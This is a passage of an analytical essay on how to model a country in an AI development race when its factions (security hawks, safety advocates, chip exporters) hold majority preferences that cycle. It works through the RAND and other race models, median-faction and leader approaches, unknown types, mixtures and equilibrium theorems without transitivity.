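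Researchers would also need to repeat the survey, because a single one can show that preferences form a cycle but not that the cycle caused a reversal. If policy changed soon after a new official took charge of drafting and the rankings stayed the same, the change of agenda setter would better explain the reversal. If many people's rankings changed after a discovery, such as evidence of chip smuggling, new information would be the better explanation. Bargaining is harder to detect with surveys, because it can change which options are available without changing how anyone ranks them. Records of negotiations would help, as would seeing what happens when the other country withdraws its side of a deal.

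For past decisions, the best substitute would be the government's internal papers. Successive drafts of the H20 and H200 decisions would show which options officials considered, who supported each one and which never reached the president. Most of these papers will probably stay secret for years. Congress could produce public evidence sooner by voting separately on a ban, on licences that need its approval and on the present system. But legislators would know the order of the votes, and some would have reason to vote against their real preferences.

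## How to model an actor whose preferences may cycle

Nobody has collected the private rankings that would show whether US preferences over AI policy are cyclic, so for now a modeller has to represent the United States without them. Modellers usually take a shortcut and stipulate what the whole country wants. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of treaties that restrain AI development, uses illustrative national values and lists among its limitations the lack of a joint equilibrium between domestic labs and governments. The shortcut is sometimes harmless, and a modeller can often check whether it is by giving the factions inside a country separate payoffs and counting votes.

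### When one player is enough

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues is simple enough to test in this way. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and exactly one of them gets there first. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country.
- x is the chance that a country on the baseline path gets there first if its rival accelerates. It is less than a half. If both countries choose the same path, each has an even chance.
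- c is the cost of the extra danger, which both countries bear if either of them accelerates.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. A country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| Country's choice | Rival takes the baseline path | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B = 6 | xA + (1 − x)B − c = 4.4 − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c = 7.6 − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c = 6 − c |

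If the rival accelerates, the country does better by accelerating too, because it bears the cost c either way. If the rival takes the baseline path, accelerating raises the country's payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 1.6 here, and lowers it by c. So if c is less than 1.6, the country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries accelerate and get 6 − c each, although they could have had 6. If c is more than 1.6, each country wants to match the other. This is a coordination game in which both could take the baseline path or both could accelerate, and both prefer the baseline path.

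Suppose a country has three equal factions that disagree only about the danger, putting c at 0.5, 1 and 4. All three prefer leading alone to a mutual race, mutual restraint to a mutual race, and a mutual race to holding back while the rival races. They can disagree only about whether leading alone is better than mutual restraint, so only two rankings are possible, and majorities can't form a cycle. The country has the ranking of its median faction, the one with the middle value of c.

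The median faction also decides how the majority compares gambles. If it prefers the plan that is less likely to lead to acceleration, every faction that fears acceleration more will agree. If it prefers the plan that is more likely to do so, every faction that fears acceleration less will agree. Either way, the median faction and those that agree with it form a majority. A modeller can therefore replace the whole country with this one faction without changing which plan the majority prefers, even when outcomes are uncertain.

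The factions could also disagree about A, B and x. Each would then compare its own c with its own value of (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the faction with the median ratio of c to that value would decide. So in the one-round RAND model, disagreement about the size of the prize or the danger can't make a country's preferences incoherent.

Averaging the factions' values of c can still mislead a modeller. In the example, the median c is 1, so the country is in a prisoner's dilemma. The mean is 1.83, which is above the 1.6 threshold for a coordination game. A modeller who used the mean would predict that the country would hold back if it were sure its rival would too, but two of its three factions would vote to accelerate even then. The mean is useful for advice if the factions' payoff scales are comparable, because it shows which policy gives them the largest total payoff.

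The same thing happens in the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a country either pauses or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They measure the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. Suppose two countries are level, the winner takes everything, and there is moderate uncertainty about the technology. By their formulas, a country that puts the harm below about 0.8 always races, and one that puts it above about 2.2 always pauses. A country between those values copies its rival. If three factions put the harm at 0.5, 1 and 10, the median faction would copy the rival. The mean is 3.8, so a modeller who used it would wrongly expect the country to pause even if its rival raced.

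### What it takes to produce a cycle

The security hawks, safety advocates and chip exporters have a majority cycle, so the one-round RAND model can't represent all of them. In that model, a mutual race is always worse than leading alone and better than falling behind, by the same amount. The exporters don't fit because they prefer a mutual race to both. They care about chip sales, which the model leaves out.

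Abraham and colleagues also have a version with many rounds, which can include chip sales. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, each country gets an interim return that depends on both countries' choices. If the chance of AGI is 20% in each round and countries stick to their choices, there are four rounds without AGI on average. An interim return of 1 per round therefore adds 4 to a country's payoff.

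A, B and x are the same as before, and the factions differ as follows:

- The hawks put c at 0.5 and gain 0.25 a round in military strength whenever their country races.
- The safety advocates put c at 4 and see no interim gains.
- The exporters put c at 1. They gain 1 a round from chip sales if both countries race and 0.5 if both restrain.

| Faction | Lead alone | Both race | Both restrain | Restrain while the rival races |
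|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security hawks | 8.1 | 6.5 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Safety advocates | 3.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Chip exporters | 6.6 | 9 | 8 | 3.4 |

Here "restrain" means the baseline path. The factions rank the first three outcomes as before, and all rank the fourth last. Majorities still prefer leading alone to a mutual race, a mutual race to mutual restraint, and mutual restraint to leading alone, so no payoffs can represent the country as a whole.

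### How the country replies to its rival

The country can still know how to respond to its rival, because each response is a vote between two options:

- If the rival restrains, the country chooses between mutual restraint and leading alone. The safety advocates and the exporters vote for restraint.
- If the rival races, the country chooses between racing and falling behind. All three factions vote to race.

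If the country does not know whether its rival will race, the hawks want to race anyway, the exporters want to race if the chance that the rival will is above 20%, and the safety advocates want to race if it is above 60%. A majority therefore wants to race whenever the chance is above 20%. The country responds as the exporters would on their own, so a modeller interested only in these responses can give it the exporters' payoffs.

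Suppose that the rival has the same three factions. Neither country would then vote to race alone or to stop alone, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. The hawks and the exporters in each country prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so they would vote down a treaty to end the race, even if inspectors could verify it perfectly. In RAND's coordination game, which has the same two stable outcomes, both countries would be glad to move from racing to restraint if they could trust each other.

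The behavior of these two countries therefore depends on where they start. If they start out restrained, neither will begin a race by itself, although majorities in both would approve a joint decision to begin one. If they start out racing, better verification won't help them stop, because lack of trust isn't what keeps them racing.

A treaty that compensated the exporters might pass. They value mutual restraint at 8 and a race at 9, so compensation worth more than 1 point to them would win their votes. If the other factions lost little by paying for it, mutual restraint would beat both a race and leading alone, and the cycle would disappear. A modeller who had used the exporters' payoffs for the whole country would also have found this treaty.

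But that modeller would be wrong about another choice. Suppose both countries are racing, and the country could stop its rival by cutting off the rival's supply of chips. The exporters would rather keep racing, but the hawks and the safety advocates would outvote them, and the country would cut off the chips. Any set of payoffs is wrong about at least one of the three votes in the cycle. Payoffs that are right about how a country responds to its rival's actions may be wrong about treaties, or about attempts to change what the rival can do.

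### When a third action leaves no best reply

Two available actions can't form a cycle, but three can. Suppose the rival is racing, depends on the country's chips and has offered a treaty. The country can now do three things:

- keep racing, so that both countries race;
- cut off the chips, so that it leads alone;
- accept the treaty, so that both countries restrain.

These are the three goals in the cycle, so whatever the country does, most of its people would prefer one of the alternatives. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, every player makes a best reply to the others, but this country has no best reply even though it knows what its rival is doing.

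Adding a third action doesn't always cause cycles. Roussel and colleagues suggest extending their own model with an option for a state to keep developing superintelligence but concentrate more on safety. They expect this to be rational only under very specific conditions, which they call a "Goldilocks-zone". This option lies between pausing and racing, so people might well disagree about whether it is best without anybody ranking it last. In that case, majorities couldn't cycle over the three options.

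### Replacing the country with people

One way to deal with a cycle is to model the people inside a country instead of treating the country as a single player. Brehm and Gates (2015) write in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad* that treating a government agency as a unified whole can explain much about its overall performance but hides internal conflicts. They prefer to study individuals because this makes it clearer how the agency's behaviour comes about and makes the explanation easier to check.

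The smallest step in this direction is to use one leader's payoffs, which is easy, but the modeller has to pick the right leader. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that an agreement not to build superintelligence is possible in principle if the chance of doom is high enough. Nothing changes if neither side builds it, while a side that builds it alone either wins or loses control. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the chance of doom is above 10%, each side prefers to hold back if the other does.

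The post supports its claim that the chance is high enough by citing Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put it at 10% or more. But neither of them can sign a treaty for the United States. If the president put the chance at 5%, she would still want to race, however worried the companies' leaders were. The post sensibly says that it leaves politics out, so its result describes what a country with those beliefs would do. A modeller still has to show whose beliefs determine the country's choice.

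We could also model an actor's preferences as a compromise between a leader and her subordinates. Jo cites a study by Lewis that treats an agency's favourite policy as a weighted average of the president's and the civil servants', but objects that this has no theoretical foundation if the head of the agency can't fully control it. An average can give the wrong answer in Jo's own model of a boss and a subordinate. In the earlier example, export controls stayed at 0 when a boss who wanted 0.5 replaced one who wanted 1.5, but an equally weighted average of the boss's and the subordinate's favourites would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.25.

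Jo gets a definite prediction because the model includes the procedure. The agency's choices can form a cycle, but the boss and the subordinate each have coherent preferences, so the modeller can work out what they will do. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if each player maximises expected utility, although the players may have to choose at random. A modeller can therefore replace a country with a game of this kind, made up of its voters, its agenda setter and the rules they follow, and be sure that the game has an equilibrium.

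Modeling such an actor is difficult because there may be several equilibria, and small details of the procedure can matter a great deal. For example, with the same order of votes, the three factions chose leading alone when they didn't look ahead and mutual restraint when they did. So a rival that knew every faction's payoffs and the exact agenda could still predict the wrong outcome.

Treating each faction or company as a single player with a clear goal is also risky. Dutta, Levine and Modica (2018), in *Collusion constrained equilibrium*, studied groups that choose the plan that best serves their goals among those their members would be willing to carry out. They found that a game between such groups may have no equilibrium, and proposed a weaker kind of solution. So an AI company with coherent goals may still be hard to model if it depends on staff who don't share them.

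### Treating the country's preferences as unknown

A modeller may be confident that whoever is in office will decide, but not know who will be in office. Game theorists handle this by giving a player a "type" that fixes its preferences and that the other players can't see. In the standard models, a player's type never changes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a state's type can change a lot, because new people take office and the people already there change their minds.

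In one model, a rival fears that the United States will use powerful AI to destroy it as an independent state. The rival can start a war now to prevent this, or wait. Let p be the chance that a restrained American government has become aggressive by the time it has the AI. If the rival waits, its expected loss is p times the harm of being destroyed. It will wait only if this loss is no greater than the harm of war, so p can be at most the harm of war divided by the harm of being destroyed. If being destroyed is ten times as bad as a war, the rival will accept at most a 10% chance that the American government becomes aggressive, however sincere the present government is.

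This limit applies only if an aggressive government would break the promise. In Patell and Guest's basic model, a government can promise restraint and attach a penalty for breaking its word. If the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from dominance, that government will keep the promise too, so the promise holds whoever is in office. But Patell and Guest think the gain could look enormous compared with ordinary penalties, such as damage to a country's reputation.

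In the country with three factions, the same approach gives a different answer from majority voting. A majority would never break mutual restraint by racing alone. But if whichever faction holds the presidency decides, the hawks would race, and the other two would show restraint if they expected the rival to. The rival then has to consider the chance that the hawks will be in office.

With the payoffs from the one-round RAND model, the rival will hold back only if that chance is no more than 1 − 1.6/c, where c is the rival's estimate of the danger. The limit is 20% if c is 2 and 60% if c is 4. So if the hawks have a one in three chance of winning the next election, a moderately worried rival (c = 2) will race and a very worried one (c = 4) will hold back.

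To use this method, a modeller needs to estimate who will be in office and has to believe that each office-holder will be coherent and in control. The method suits the American presidency better than Congress. It also suits long races better than short ones, because power has more time to change hands. By November 2026, many forecasters expected AI to match the best human researchers within a year or two, so governments already in office may make some of the most important decisions.

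### Keeping the country as one player

A modeller who knows too little about a country's procedures to split it into several players can keep it as one player and assume something weaker than a coherent ranking.

The modest option is to predict a set of outcomes, such as the uncovered set. This set leaves out a policy if some other policy beats both it and everything it beats. If the country in the example could also restrain while its rival raced, the set would exclude only that option. The rival would learn only that the country won't simply fall behind, but this could still be useful. For example, the rival could stockpile chips so that it would survive being cut off and could still sign a treaty or keep racing. But a model that allows three outcomes out of four is hard to prove wrong.

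A more ambitious approach is to let the country mix its options. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give an example in which 100 delegates consider four proposals for dividing a national budget between education, transport, health and the military. Majorities prefer A to B by 70 votes to 30, B to C by 55 to 45, and C to A by 55 to 45, while D loses badly to A and C, so no proposal beats all the others. But a mix of one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C is at least as good as every alternative under the rule they propose. This mix gives 25% of the budget to education, 26.7% to transport, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military.

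C gets the largest weight because it beats A, the only proposal that beats B by a wide margin. Brandl and Brandt's rule compares two mixtures by picking an option at random from each and asking a random delegate which is better. The group prefers the mixture that is more likely to win. They proved that if the group's preferences don't have to be transitive, this is the only rule that treats everybody equally and satisfies versions of Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions.

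The method also gives the stamp collector a way to protect her money. Brandl and Brandt argue that someone with cyclic preferences is vulnerable because she has to choose one whole option at a time. If she could have an even chance of each of the three stamps, she would not want to swap that chance for any single stamp.

Researchers already use this idea to evaluate AI agents, because people's combined judgments about which agent is better can also cycle. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) explains that the best mixture always exists and can be found using only two-way comparisons.

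The idea works less well for a country in an AI race. Each majority among the three factions is two to one, so the best mixture would be an equal chance of leading alone, racing and restraint. But under the payoffs in the earlier table, two of the three factions would prefer certain restraint, which would give the safety advocates 6 instead of an average of 3.9 and the exporters 8 instead of 7.9. A majority would therefore reject the mixture. Brandl and Brandt avoid this by assuming that people care only about which option is more likely to be better, not how much better it is. They admit that even for budgets they need restrictive assumptions, which rule out diminishing returns and programmes that work better together.

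### Equilibrium without transitive preferences

Economists have also found conditions under which a whole game has an equilibrium even if its players' preferences are circular. The best-known result is in Shafer and Sonnenschein's *Equilibrium in abstract economies without ordered preferences* (1975). Their model replaces each player's payoffs with the set of actions that the player would prefer to its current one in a given situation. The game is in equilibrium if this set is empty for every player.

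Shafer and Sonnenschein proved that an equilibrium exists under conditions that are roughly as follows:

- Each player's actions form a continuous range with limits, and a player can always choose something between two available actions.
- Tiny changes in what anyone does never reverse a strict preference.
- No action is a mixture of actions that the player likes better.

In *Existence of Maximal Elements and Equilibria in Linear Topological Spaces*, Yannelis and Prabhakar later gave a new proof of a closely related result, allowing for infinitely many goods and players.

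The result is useful if each country has only one thing to decide. Suppose two countries each choose their pace of AI development by majority vote, and that people in each country have single-peaked preferences over their own country's pace, whatever pace the rival chooses. Each country's best reply is then the median of its people's favourite paces. An equilibrium exists even if majority preferences over the final outcomes cycle.

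The theorem doesn't help when a country has to decide two things at once, as the three officials on the earlier map did. Suppose their policy is (3, 1.5), where the first number is the pace of development and the second is the tightness of export controls. Officials A and B would both prefer (3, 1), A and C would prefer (2.5, 1.8), and B and C would prefer (3.5, 1.8). The policy (3, 1.5) lies inside the triangle formed by those three, so it is a mixture of policies that majorities prefer to it, which violates the theorem's last condition. That condition must fail somewhere whenever such a map has no Condorcet winner, because otherwise the theorem would guarantee one. So the theorem is least useful for the groups that the chaos theorems describe.

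Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that an equilibrium exists. There may be many equilibria, and the theorem gives a modeller no way to choose between them or to work out how much a country would give up to move from one to another.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in how much a modeller has to know about the inside of a country.

| Method | What it assumes | Main cost |
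|---|---|---|
| Use the median faction | People differ along one line, such as fear of disaster | Fails if a faction cares about something else |
| Use one leader | She decides and others carry it out | Ignores vetoes, advisers and staff |
| Model the procedure | The modeller knows the rules, who makes proposals and how far voters look ahead | Small details can change the result |
| Treat the type as unknown | Whoever is in office decides | Needs the chance of each type |
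| Predict a set of outcomes | The modeller knows majority preferences but not the procedure | May rule out very little |
| Predict a mixture | Policies can be mixed and strength of preference doesn't matter | A real majority might reject the mixture |
| Use equilibrium theory without transitivity | Choices are continuous and meet the condition on mixtures | Shows that an equilibrium exists but not which one will happen |

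A modeller could choose between them like this:

1. List the outcomes that matter to the question, including any that a treaty or a third action could bring about.
2. Estimate how each faction values them, and count the votes for each pair.
3. If the same median faction decides every comparison, use its payoffs for the whole country.
4. If there is a cycle, check whether the question depends on it. For a choice between two actions with the rival's behaviour fixed, a simple count of votes is enough.
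5. If the question does depend on the cycle, model the procedure if its rules are known. Use a leader's payoffs if she can both make the decision and get it carried out, and treat her type as unknown if she might leave office first.
6. If none of this is known, predict a set of outcomes and look for plans that would work reasonably well for all of them.

Finally, a modeller should check whether the conclusion survives a change in the factions' sizes. In the one-round RAND example, the factions put c at 0.5, 1 and 4. If the majority decides, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until the most worried faction makes up more than half of the country. If the modeller uses the mean instead, and the other two factions stay equal in size, the game becomes a coordination game when the most worried faction reaches only about 26%. Between 26% and 50%, the result depends entirely on whether the modeller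 uses majority rule or the mean, so a paper that reported only one of them would look much more certain than it should.

The cycle between the hawks, safety advocates and exporters persists under much larger changes in the factions' sizes, because any two factions outvote the third as long as each has less than half of the votes. If the country were 45% hawks, 45% safety advocates and 10% exporters, majorities would cycle exactly as they did with equal thirds, and a majority would still reject a treaty that ended the race.

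But in that country, the treaty would pass if just over half of the exporters changed their minds. Those who switched would be less than 6% of the population. A modeller should therefore vary what the factions want as well as how large they are, starting with any small group whose votes decide the result.
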